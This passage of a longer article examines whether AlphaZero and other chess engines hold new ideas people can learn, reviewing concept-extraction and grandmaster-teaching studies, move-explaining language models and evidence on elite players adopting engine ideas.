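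Three experts on chess composition then reviewed the booklet, according to *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025). They praised it overall but found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic, and the grandmaster Jonathan Levitt judged the endgame compositions "not yet at a prize-winning level". Only one puzzle appealed to all three. In it, White begins with 1.Rg6+, which leaves both rooks open to capture, and then moves the queen from a7 back to a1. From there the queen reaches f6 with a winning attack, whichever rook Black takes first.

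In a September 2026 follow-up, *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues let the user choose a puzzle's theme, place some of its pieces or specify its winning move. Training by reward raised the share of positions with a single solution and the right theme from 22% to 42%. But the share that also counted as counter-intuitive puzzles under the earlier definition fell from 0.41% to 0.23%. Another version of the training raised this second share to 0.85%, but the network soon began to repeat itself. Selkee and colleagues prevented this by giving the network a random winning move to build each position around. Even then, puzzles with similar themes tended to use similar ideas.

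### New ideas or better coverage

The results of Zahavy and colleagues are evidence of better coverage, but not of new ideas. In eight popular openings, the group's players chose different moves, all of which grandmasters had already played. Puzzle tests cannot reveal a new idea, since somebody has to know the solution to mark the answer. The training bonus for variety also rewards differences in where the pieces stand, which a player can achieve while following the same principles.

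The generated puzzles come closer to something new. In one that Sadler picked out, White promotes a pawn to a knight and threatens a smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king shut in by its own pieces. Black can avoid the mate. Sadler wrote that he had not seen this combination before, but promotion to a knight and smothered mate are both old ideas, and one expert's memory is weaker evidence than a search of earlier games and compositions. Veeriah and colleagues describe the puzzles as new variations on existing themes.

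Variety could still help an engine find new ideas, because an engine cannot learn from positions it never reaches. But the Penrose experiment and the defences in Go suggest that reaching more positions is not enough. In both cases, the program learned from extra practice how to handle the positions it had seen and similar ones, while a person who grasped the principle could have applied it more widely.

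## Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

One way to test whether AlphaZero has anything new to teach people is to show strong players examples of its play, then see whether they do better on new positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four grandmasters in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and published a revised version in PNAS, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and several had taken part in the earlier search for human concepts inside AlphaZero.

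The team needed a method that, unlike a probe, does not require labelled concepts. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps solve a task and includes nothing superfluous. They used "superhuman knowledge" to mean either knowledge that people lack or new ways of reasoning with knowledge they already have. This is a looser standard than requiring a new concept, which affects how much the results prove.

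### From a search to a concept vector

For each position, the method first compares the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line it rejected, meaning one with an estimated value at least 0.2 lower or one that the search visited clearly less often. Schut and colleagues assume that there is a reason for AlphaZero's preference and that this reason is reflected in the network's activations throughout the preferred line.

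A concept vector is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. As with a probe, the weighted sum of the activations gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The program looks for the vector with the smallest weights that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one after every move:

minimise ‖v‖₁ so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

- v is the concept vector, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of its weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the weights to zero.
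- z⁺ₜ holds the activations after t half-moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those after t half-moves of the rejected line.
- T is the length of the lines, either 5 or 10 half-moves.

Suppose that a layer has only three activations and the lines are two half-moves long:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After half-move 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| After half-move 2 | 4, 1, 1.5 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, −1, 0.5 |

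The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen line a lead of 1 both times. So does (0, 0.5, 3), but its weights add up to 3.5 instead of 1, so the program picks (1, 0, 0). (As printed, the formula also allows a vector of zeros, which scores both lines the same. A working program therefore has to demand some minimum lead, and this example demands 1.)

A plan can also aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, the program reverses the inequality and looks for a vector that scores lower along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. For longer lines, it also compares the chosen line with rejected continuations that branch off later, which makes the vector less likely to mix unrelated ideas.

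A real layer has 16,384 activations, far more than the number of comparisons, so some vector will nearly always fit them. To test whether the vectors meant anything, Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts people had already labelled, and held back some of the examples. Vectors for the presence of a type of piece ordered 99% of the unseen comparisons correctly. The figure was 92% for strategic themes from a puzzle collection and 76% for terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation. A meaningless vector would get about half right. For the pieces, as few as ten examples were often enough.

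They also added a little of a theme's vector to the network's activations, and the network then solved more puzzles on that theme. This shows that the vector affects which move the network prefers. But they tested only themes that already had names, so the experiment supports the method more than it supports any particular new concept.

### Which candidates survived

AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself from a range of openings. From these games, the researchers kept 3,974 positions in which the finished network and a version from training step 512,000 preferred different moves. The finished network was 75 Elo points stronger, which gives it an expected score of 0.61 per game against the earlier version. The differences between the two reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training, when it was already very strong.

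For each vector, the team then collected prototypes, which are other positions where the vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. To test whether the concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student to copy the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

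Students learned a concept faster from its own prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. The prototypes also made them better at random positions, so some of what they learned was general. Schut and colleagues report that the 20% rule removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

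In the printed examples, the student is AlphaZero after only 16,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues found that a version at that stage lost all 100 games against one trained for twice as long. A student this weak also lacks many ordinary ideas, so the teaching test shows that a vector picks out positions with something learnable in common, but not that a grandmaster would need to be taught it.

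The novelty test compares 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with 17,184 from grandmasters' games. The team ran both sets through AlphaZero's network, which gives two tables for each layer, one per set, with a row for every position and a column for every activation. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions among its rows. A table with the rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) has rank 1 because the rows are multiples of one another, and adding the row (1, 0) raises the rank to 2.

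In layer 19, the last before the network splits into policy and value parts, AlphaZero's positions had rank 8,269 and the grandmasters' positions had rank 7,857. In a layer of the policy part, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544, while the layers the team examined in the value part showed almost no difference. Schut and colleagues read the extra directions, about 5% in layer 19, as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games do not.

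The team then gave each remaining concept a novelty score. They rebuilt its vector as closely as possible from a fixed number of directions taken from human games, did the same with directions from AlphaZero's games, and subtracted the second squared error from the first. For example, suppose the vector is (2, 1, 2). If the human directions can supply only the first two numbers, the error is 2² = 4. If AlphaZero's can supply only the first and third, the error is 1² = 1, and the novelty score is 4 − 1 = 3. The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both.

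The difference in rank may arise only because AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues reply that the raw input has a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games than for human ones, 728 against 730. This reply is weaker than it sounds. There are only 736 ways to put one piece on one square, excluding pawns on squares they cannot occupy, and any large sample of games will include nearly all of them. The input rank is therefore probably close to its maximum in both sets, and it reveals little about how the pieces combine, which is what the later layers respond to.

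The novelty score has a related problem. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's positions should describe them better than grandmasters' positions do, even when the chess idea is familiar. The score is also computed using AlphaZero's network, which learned from its own games and may represent human ideas less richly. And a sample of grandmaster games includes only ideas that were played, not those that players considered and rejected or published only in analysis. The score can show that something is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of grandmasters' play, but this would also be true of a familiar idea that AlphaZero values differently.

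### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One puzzle comes from an opening, with White to play move nine. Black has a knight on d4, a pawn on e5 that protects it, and a bishop on g7 behind another knight on f6. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops the bishop and attacks the knight on d4. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. If Black drives the bishop away with 9...h6, the bishop goes to e3 after all, and the only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

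The line 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 shows why that matters. Black's last move opens the diagonal for the bishop on g7, which now attacks White's queen. White leaves the queen there and takes the knight with 13.hxg4, and after 13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4 has a bishop, a knight and a pawn for the queen. These are worth two points less than the queen on Shannon's scale, but the capture on g4 has opened the h-file towards Black's castled king. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better if Black's pawn is on h6 but lost if it is on h7.

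The preprint notes that human players have long made provocative bishop moves to induce pawn weaknesses. The part it calls "potentially novel" is the plan to give up the queen for a long-term advantage, which works only because of the pawn weakness. Most queen sacrifices win something quickly, but here White continues developing pieces.

In AlphaZero's main line, Black exchanges knights on f3 at move nine and there is no queen sacrifice. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" and explained, without mentioning the queen, that with the pawn on h6, Black's advance ...f5 is less good and White's g-pawn has a target. Players can therefore appreciate the move through familiar ideas. Sacrificing material for lasting activity is also an old idea, as Petrosian's 1953 game shows.

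Another puzzle for the same concept vector looks quite different. White plays the quiet 21.Qd2, preparing to push the b-pawn even though White's king is behind it on b1. In AlphaZero's line, the push opens the b-file, and White's rooks move across from f1 and h3 to attack Black's king. The grandmaster had preferred 21.g5, a pawn advance on the other side of the board.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what these two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses, which would fit many good moves. They also linked the new vectors to human concepts by checking which vectors and concepts tend to be present in the same positions. This vector's strongest links were to space and recapturing, but the finished graph of these links contains 29% of all possible ones, so nearly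 every concept connects to many others.

### What the four grandmasters did

According to the preprint, the players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and one between 2600 and 2700. Kramnik had studied AlphaZero's games with DeepMind for years, so its style was not new to him.

The team chose such strong players because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best in a "zone of proximal development", which contains what they cannot yet do alone but can do with help. If AlphaZero's concepts lie just beyond human chess knowledge, the best players should be closest to them.

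Each player worked at home and saw four puzzles for each of three concepts, or four concepts in one case. The study had three phases:

1. The player had two hours to choose a move in each puzzle and write down their reasoning. With 12 puzzles, that is ten minutes each.
2. The player had one hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, which were the main line and a few alternatives from a search of up to 10,000 simulations. There was no explanation in words.
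3. The player had two hours for new puzzles from the same concepts.

The researchers split the puzzles between the first and last phases at random, and they never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the written reasoning was not wrong. The journal article gives the numbers of puzzles solved:

| Player | Before seeing solutions | After seeing solutions |
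|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which is 7 of 16. The journal article lists 15 puzzles but repeats the preprint's improvement of 6 percentage points, although 7 of 15 would make it 9. The discrepancy makes little difference to the total.

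All four players improved, which would happen one time in sixteen if chance alone decided whether each player went up or down. The overall score nearly doubled, a gain of 22 points. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gain would be about 4 to 40 points. Player 1 accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions, and without that player the gain would be too small to distinguish from luck.

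Counting by concept gives a similar result. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. By chance alone, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but its own counts, with a net gain of eleven puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported error suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

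### What the players may have learned instead

The grandmaster study had no control group. Players might have done better after spending an hour with any twelve of AlphaZero's solutions, because they would have learned what kind of move the researchers were looking for. The student networks did have this control, in the form of random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of players who studied random solutions, or a final test on concepts the players had not seen, would show whether they had learned a concept or just got used to AlphaZero.

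Schut and colleagues accept that the study may have primed the players to look for complex and counter-intuitive moves. They argue that top players should be less open to priming than weaker players because top players already look for such moves when they analyse, but they say the size of the effect is unclear. The researchers gave each player different concepts because the players had little time and the researchers could not know in advance which concepts people could learn. This was reasonable for an exploratory study, but it meant that no concept had more than four puzzles in either test.

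The scoring treats AlphaZero's move as the right answer, although other moves were just as good in some puzzles. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero played 58...g4, which forces an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that Black should keep playing, since Black runs no risk and White could easily go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". In another puzzle, the team concedes that many moves were viable and that the position taught nothing. They had decided not to require a clear gap between the best move and the rest because that would have left mostly tactical puzzles, and they were interested in strategic ones.

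The team compared AlphaZero's estimate of each position with the results of self-play from it, and removed positions where the estimate fluctuated along the line, as well as endgames with a known solution. The checks they list do not include another engine or a separately trained AlphaZero. Some of the "correct" answers could therefore be accidents of one training run, since in every puzzle a version of the network only 75 points weaker preferred a different move, and separate runs had disagreed even about the Berlin defence. The team published all the puzzles, so anybody can test them with a current engine. They did not release AlphaZero, its games or the grandmasters' individual answers, so outsiders cannot repeat the extraction of the concepts.

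The scoring may also understate what the players learned. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the last phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The researchers attributed this to overthinking, or to players trusting the strategies they already knew.

The most serious problem for the claim of novelty is that the concepts are hard to name, and nobody can search earlier games and books for an idea without knowing what to look for. The researchers reply that any description will resemble existing ideas, because the words themselves come from those ideas, and that a truly new concept might need a new term. They add that an idea related to known ones can still be new in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces. Both points are fair, but they make the claim very hard to refute, since any resemblance to an old idea can be blamed on the description.

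When the team can describe a concept in words, the idea is usually familiar. In one of their puzzles, most players would continue attacking the king with a rook capture on h5, but AlphaZero plays 37.Qc1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The team describes the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and play on both wings is one of the easiest themes to find in earlier human games. The grandmasters called some moves "something new" or "not natural", which is better evidence that the moves surprised them than that the moves rest on a new principle.

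### Missing the idea or missing the calculation

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that scores before training were also low because people often know a concept and see it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something in the variations that follow. In the 9.Bg5 puzzle, one pawn step decides whether White is winning or losing after the queen sacrifice. A player who missed that step may have lacked AlphaZero's calculation rather than its concepts.

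Some of the other puzzles support this reading. In one, AlphaZero retreats its queen to a1 while Black is preparing to advance on the kingside. The grandmaster wrote that this threat would have made it worrying to keep the queens on the board, but that AlphaZero has a hard-to-spot tactical answer. Schut and colleagues agree that AlphaZero can take such risks because it calculates more, and that computing capacity cannot be passed on to people, but they argue that it can still lead AlphaZero to ideas that people can learn.

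The scores also give their side some support. The players improved after an hour with the solutions to other puzzles, which should hardly have helped if they had lacked only calculation, since every position needs its own. They probably learned to take seriously some kinds of move that they used to dismiss. The team's explanation is similar. The opening rules that human players learn, such as developing pieces, controlling the centre and bringing the king to safety, influence which ideas they consider in a position. AlphaZero never learned these rules, and it gives less weight to material and more to space and activity.

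One player who failed to learn a concept considered AlphaZero's move, 18.a4, but rejected it because Black's reply 18...Rc5 seemed to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero continues by pushing the pawn to a5 and a6 to weaken Black's position. The player found the right move but judged the resulting position differently, as expected if the concept revalues a known idea.

The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that strong players can learn something about AlphaZero's choices from a few examples. It gives weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts behind the vectors, and no strong evidence that any of those concepts was new to chess.

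### Putting an engine's judgement into words

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid having to put the concepts into words. Others have tried to produce verbal explanations by combining a strong chess engine, which doesn't explain its moves, with a language model, which explains fluently but plays less well. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, judge an explanation by whether it helps a player choose better moves. Language models write the explanations by describing the strategy Stockfish found, and the same models stand in for human players in the automatic tests.

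Queen, a model from Princeton, plays and explains its own moves. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a Leela network with 240 million weights to a language model with about 3 billion. The connection lets the language model read the activations of Leela's layers while it writes. Training had three stages:

1. The connection learned to answer simple questions about positions, such as which pieces stand on the g-file or which moves give check, at first for the current position and then for positions several moves ahead.
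2. The whole model learned the format of an explanation from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model.
3. The model explained a position and the positions after three promising moves. Another language model merged the three later explanations into a better one for the original position, and Queen trained on the result. The team ran seven rounds of this.

The last stage follows the same logic as AlphaZero's cycle, with written analysis in place of visit counts. Here are the results, on a rating scale tied to Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2,730 in fast games:

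| Model | Rating | Puzzles with a sound first move |
|---|---|---|
| Before the seven rounds | 1,782 | 73.9% |
| Same stage, without Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Same stage, with Leela but without the questions about positions | 514 | 1.3% |
| Queen, after the seven rounds | 2,697 | 91.6% |

The scale gives a rating of 514 to a model that loses all 32 of its test games, so the model's true rating may be lower. The fair way to judge Leela's contribution is to compare 514 with 1,782, because Bhaskar and colleagues did not put the model without Leela through the seven rounds. The result shows that the language model could not easily learn chess from a written list of the pieces and their squares, but could use what Leela's network had already learned.

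Queen's words may not describe Leela's reasons. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 538 of 1,000 positions that had at least five nearly equal moves. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a good sign because it means Queen is not just copying Leela's move and inventing a justification. But readers cannot learn why Leela plays as it does from an explanation of a move Leela would not play.

Queen's explanations are uneven. In general positions, 97.1% of its recommended moves were sound, but only 66.6% of the lines it gave in support were free of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how well the explanations used chess concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave Queen 2.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and itself 3.61, though it may have favoured its own work. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that the repeated rounds cannot teach Queen to describe patterns it has never seen described, and that false descriptions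 can carry over from one round to the next.

Queen's vocabulary comes from human writing about chess, through the language models that supplied its examples. In another experiment, the team replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's examples with sentences built from the terms of Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation. The resulting model was stronger than Queen at each of the four stages they compared, with 2,497 against 2,346 at the last. Human terms are evidently enough to get such a system started, but if Leela's network contains an idea without a name, nothing in this training would lead Queen to invent a name for it.

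Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the grandmaster study, prefers to teach such concepts through examples rather than words. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. According to the excerpt, the grandmasters' comments suggested that they explicitly understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it is difficult to judge how completely. Huckins also doubts that the method would work outside chess, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they could not fully explain to their peers. A chess player can use a good move without being able to explain why it works.

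## Whether elite chess players adopted the engines' ideas

At the Norway Chess tournament in June 2019, Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, called AlphaZero his hero and said it had changed the way he played: "Essentially, I have become a very different player in terms of style." *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), a study of whether engines have made the best players better, opens with this remark.

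A player's own account is good evidence of where an idea came from, but Carlsen may have misjudged how much he changed or why. Dates offer a check, since players could only learn from games and programs they had access to:

| When | Engines | Elite play |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | Veselin Topalov tries an early h-pawn advance, 3.h4, against Anish Giri |
| December 2017 | DeepMind releases 10 AlphaZero games | |
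| 2018 | Leela becomes available to everyone | Carlsen's unbeaten run begins in July, and he prepares a new opening idea for November's title match |
| December 2018 | DeepMind releases another 200 games | |
| 2019 | *Game Changer* appears in January | 3.h4 reaches top tournaments, Daniil Dubov revives a rare defence, and Carlsen credits AlphaZero |
| August 2020 | Stockfish adopts NNUE | |

Carlsen's remark fits these dates. In January 2020 the Spanish journalist García wrote in *El chip que inspira al genio* that AlphaZero had made Carlsen's play much more attractive over the past year, which places the change just after the second release. Bilalić and colleagues date it slightly earlier, to 2018, when Carlsen began to favour active pieces over material and to sacrifice for long-term advantages.

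Carlsen played 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020, a record for elite tournaments. He won 42 and drew 83, a score of 66.8%, which the Elo formula predicts against opponents rated about 121 points lower. At his 2019 rating of 2,872, that means opponents averaging about 2,750, which is normal for elite events. His rating had also been 2,872 in 2013, four years before AlphaZero became known. The run may show that he could play more adventurously without losing, but it doesn't show that the new style won him more points.

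### The h-pawn against the Grünfeld

The early h-pawn advance is the idea people most often credit to the new engines. In the Grünfeld and King's Indian defences, Black puts a pawn on g6 and a bishop behind it on g7. After 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 g6, White can play 3.h4, planning to push the pawn to h5 and attack g6. This goes against the usual advice to develop pieces and fight for the centre first.

Topalov played 3.h4 against Giri at the 2016 Candidates tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, according to ChessBase's *New – 3.h4 against the King's Indian and Grünfeld*. That was more than a year before AlphaZero's first games. Yet ChessBase's *Assault on the fianchetto* describes Alexander Grischuk's 2019 game against Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in Riga as one of the first high-level games with the move. Carlsen also played it against Vachier-Lagrave in a blitz game that year. ChessBase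 (2023) lists Carlsen, Ding Liren and Vachier-Lagrave among the players who had done well with it by June 2023, when Fabiano Caruana had just used it to beat Vachier-Lagrave in Bucharest.

White can also advance the h-pawn later in the Grünfeld. Doknjas writes that one such approach became much more popular from 2019, when neural-network engines came into wide use at the top level. He gives no figures, and nobody appears to have published a count of h-pawn advances in master games over time. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, a 2020 paper, describes AlphaZero's influence on h-pawn play as anecdotal.

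Later writers have been more confident without having better evidence. The sociologist Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, writes that grandmasters almost immediately adopted the strategy of pushing pawns at the edge of the board, and that it is now common in elite chess. He cites *Game Changer*, which documents how AlphaZero played but came out in January 2019, too early to show what grandmasters did afterwards.

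The dates of the top-level games suggest that the advance spread after 2018, but without a yearly count they don't show how far it spread or how much of the increase was due to engines.

### Where old and new engines disagreed

Positions in which older and newer engines recommend different moves are more informative, because if players switch from the older engines' move to the newer engines' move, the new engines are a likely cause. Doknjas's *The AI Revolution in Chess*, a book on top-level games from 2018 to 2021, gives a good example from the Catalan, an opening in which White puts a bishop on g2 and often lets Black take a pawn on c4.

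The line runs 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 d5 4.g3 Be7 5.Bg2 O-O 6.O-O dxc4 7.Qc2 b5 8.a4 b4 9.Nfd2. Older engines favoured 9...c6, which leaves Black with an extra pawn but undeveloped pieces. Hikaru Nakamura had played the line several times and come out of the opening well. In Moscow in 2019, Grischuk let him keep the pawn, brought his own king to g2, pushed his pawns to f4 and h6, and won in 54 moves. In a game against Stockfish that year, Leela also gave up the pawn in this line, pushed its h-pawn to h6, and reached an overwhelming position.

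Doknjas thinks Grischuk most likely prepared the king move with a neural-network engine. This inference is reasonable because older engines misjudged this type of position, and Grischuk wrote that they gave conflicting evidence. A mistake by Nakamura also contributed to Grischuk's win. He could have reached a satisfactory position with 25...c5 but moved his king into the corner instead.

Carlsen used a different idea in the same line against Ding Liren in Croatia in 2019. He played 9...Nd5 10.Nxc4 c5 11.dxc5 Ba6, so Black was the one giving up a pawn for quick development. It was his first win against Ding at a classical (slow) time control. Carlsen said afterwards that he had prepared the idea for his 2018 title match against Caruana. Only ten AlphaZero games were public when that match began, so if an engine suggested the idea, it was probably Leela or an older program. Ding could still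 have reached an equal endgame on move 28, so the opening gave Carlsen a playable position but not a winning one.

Other players found an answer to Carlsen's system within months. Later in 2019 the grandmaster Boris Gelfand met it with 17.h4, which Doknjas calls an extremely critical test, and won. This fits the tendency to avoid popular moves reported in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*.

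Dubov, one of Carlsen's assistants for the 2018 match, revived a rare line of the Tarrasch Defence in 2019. In this defence, Black accepts a weak pawn on d5 in return for active pieces. On move seven, Dubov captured White's pawn on d4, and he then put his bishop on c5, a more active square than the traditional e7. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (2/2)*, writes that the system is based on ideas that newer engines suggested, including early h-pawn advances and pawn sacrifices. Older engines gave White a comfortable advantage in one of its main positions.

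Dubov used the system to beat Maxim Rodshtein in Netanya, pushing his h-pawn to h4 by move 15. He had evidently adopted the plan, but he didn't play it as an engine would. Neural-network engines would have pushed the pawn to h3 on move 17, and the push would still have been very strong a move later, but Dubov exchanged the pawn on g3.

At the World Rapid Championship in Moscow that December, Carlsen drew with the same defence against Hrant Melkumyan and beat Levon Aronian with it, giving up his h-pawn for active pieces. Carlsen may have learned the system from Dubov. Tracing an idea to an engine is difficult because, once one player has used the idea successfully, others can copy that player.

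Doknjas concludes that in every popular opening the new engines found new ideas and drew attention to old ones, such as the h-pawn advance. He chose his examples to illustrate the engines' influence, so they show that elite players adopted some ideas the engines had revalued, but not how common this was.

### First moves hardly changed

In *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026*, Olson (2026) counted opening moves in 1.2 million tournament games. The data include every recorded game before 1970 and, after that, only games in which both players were rated at least 2400. Since the 1970s, the shares of the main first moves have changed by less than 10 percentage points. White opens with 1.e4 in about 43% of games, 1.d4 in 37%, 1.Nf3 in 11% and 1.c4 in 7%.

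The hypermodern school, whose theory of controlling the centre from a distance was new at the time, changed players' first moves far more than anything in the engine era has. Between 1900 and 1909, Black answered 1.d4 with 1...Nf6 in less than 3% of games. By the 1920s the share was more than half, and 1...Nf6 has remained the most common reply.

AlphaZero's opening preferences did not spread either. Olson notes that it came to favour 1.d4 and 1.c4 later in its training, but players did not abandon 1.e4. This was sensible, because separate training runs can end with different preferences and the main first moves may all lead to a draw with perfect play.

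The revival of 1...e5 as a reply to 1.e4 does look like the work of engines, though it began long before any self-taught engine existed. The move fell to about a fifth of games in the 1990s and has since climbed back to almost 40%. Olson attributes the recovery to engines making the solid Berlin and Petroff defences respectable again. But the Lichess post *How have White's Responses to the Najdorf Changed over the Years?* dates the recovery from about 2000, the year Kramnik beat Kasparov with the Berlin. Most of the engines that could have contributed were therefore conventional.

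Olson finds that the changes have moved deeper into the openings, and the Lichess post gives an example from the Najdorf, a variation of the Sicilian Defence (1.e4 c5). In classical games between players rated above 2400, all of White's major sixth moves have become less common in recent years, while less familiar ones have become more common. White's 6.Rg1, a rook move that prepares to advance the g-pawn, began to spread around 2020, and 6.Bd3 is more popular than ever. The timing is consistent with the influence of neural-network engines, but the post does not test whether they were the cause.

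### Whether top players' moves got better

In *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta asked whether human players had been adopting AlphaZero's ideas. Some later researchers cite the paper as evidence that AlphaZero influenced the style of professionals, but Schut and colleagues write only that it raised "preliminary questions". The cautious reading is safer, since an influence on style could mean anything from one champion making more sacrifices to a change in how everybody plays.

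Bilalić and colleagues measured the quality of moves instead. They studied the 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65 in each year from 1985 to 2021. They used moves 11 to 60 of tournament games at classical time controls, to leave out memorized openings and very late endgames. This gave 11.6 million moves, half by the chosen players and half by their opponents.

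The researchers compared each move with the choice of Stockfish 16, searching to depth 15. Their main measure was accuracy, which reflects how far a player's moves fall short of the engine's. It treats a slip from +8 to +6 as less serious than one from 0 to −2. Both lose two pawns in the engine's evaluation, but the first player is still winning easily. The researchers also counted how often players chose the engine's move and how often they made errors of various sizes.

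To find out whether play improved suddenly, they fitted models in which quality could jump in some year and then follow a new trend. The computer estimated the year from the data. If neural-network engines had quickly made the best players better, the model should have placed a jump in the late 2010s:

| Group | Correlation between accuracy and the rating of the best public engine | General trend | Estimated year of a jump in accuracy |
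|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.75 | Improvement from the mid to late 1990s until the early 2010s, then a plateau and a slight fall | None |
| Top 20 under 20 | 0.57 | Steady improvement, fastest in the late 1990s | About 1999 |
| Top 20 over 65 | 0.52 | Uneven until the mid-2010s, then improvement | Mid-2010s |

The high correlation for the top 20 does not show that engines caused the improvement, because engines and players both got stronger over these decades, and any two things that rise over time will be correlated. The jump around 1999 among young players is better evidence, because it came when home computers and the internet gave them strong engines and large collections of games. But the engines and the collections arrived together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

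Only the older players improved in the late 2010s, and their improvement began before the new engines came out. It may also be an artefact of the data, which included only a few hundred of this group's decisions in the early years, compared with almost a thousand by the time they improved.

Bilalić and colleagues found no significant effect of neural-network engines on the very best players, "at least, not yet". Carlsen's figures are consistent with this. His moves were closest to the engine's around 2012 and 2013, and his play in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but did not quite reach that level.

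The result reversed an earlier one. In the conference abstract *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) had reported, based on 2.8 million decisions, that adult elite players "derived considerable benefits" from neural-network engines. One sentence in the full article's introduction still claims a marked improvement in the late 2010s, but the article's results contradict it.

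When the researchers fitted models to the top 20 players alone, the best models put a jump in accuracy in the mid-2000s, but they did hardly better than models that put a decline in the late 2010s. The data therefore do not show when the best players' accuracy changed, or even whether it rose or fell, so a different sample could easily give a different answer. The full article deserves more weight than the abstract because it uses four times as many decisions and checks its models by predicting the games with Black from those with White, and vice versa.

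The size of the increase also depends on which players are studied. An earlier study of world champions and their opponents, by Strittmatter and colleagues, found that the share of moves matching the engine's choice rose by more than 8% between 1995 and 2010. Bilalić and colleagues found a rise of about 2% for the top 20 over the same years.

### Why style can change while accuracy does not

Carlsen may have been right about his style even though his accuracy did not improve. Accuracy measures how much worse a move is than the best one available. A player who starts choosing pawn sacrifices over quiet exchanges that an engine rates as equally good changes his style without changing his accuracy.

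The study also starts at move 11, so it leaves out the moves where the new ideas are easiest to see, such as 3.h4 and Dubov's bishop move on move eight. It covers the positions that follow from these moves, but not the decision to play them. An opening idea could therefore reach every elite tournament without directly affecting the study's results.

The benchmark should not have hidden the new ideas, however. Stockfish 16 learned to evaluate positions partly from Leela's data, so it rates the long-term sacrifices of self-taught engines much higher than older versions would have. If elite players had adopted these ideas and used them well, the improvement would have been more likely to show up with this benchmark than with Stockfish 8. The lack of improvement is therefore more significant, although a search to depth 15 may still misjudge sacrifices that take 20 moves to pay off.

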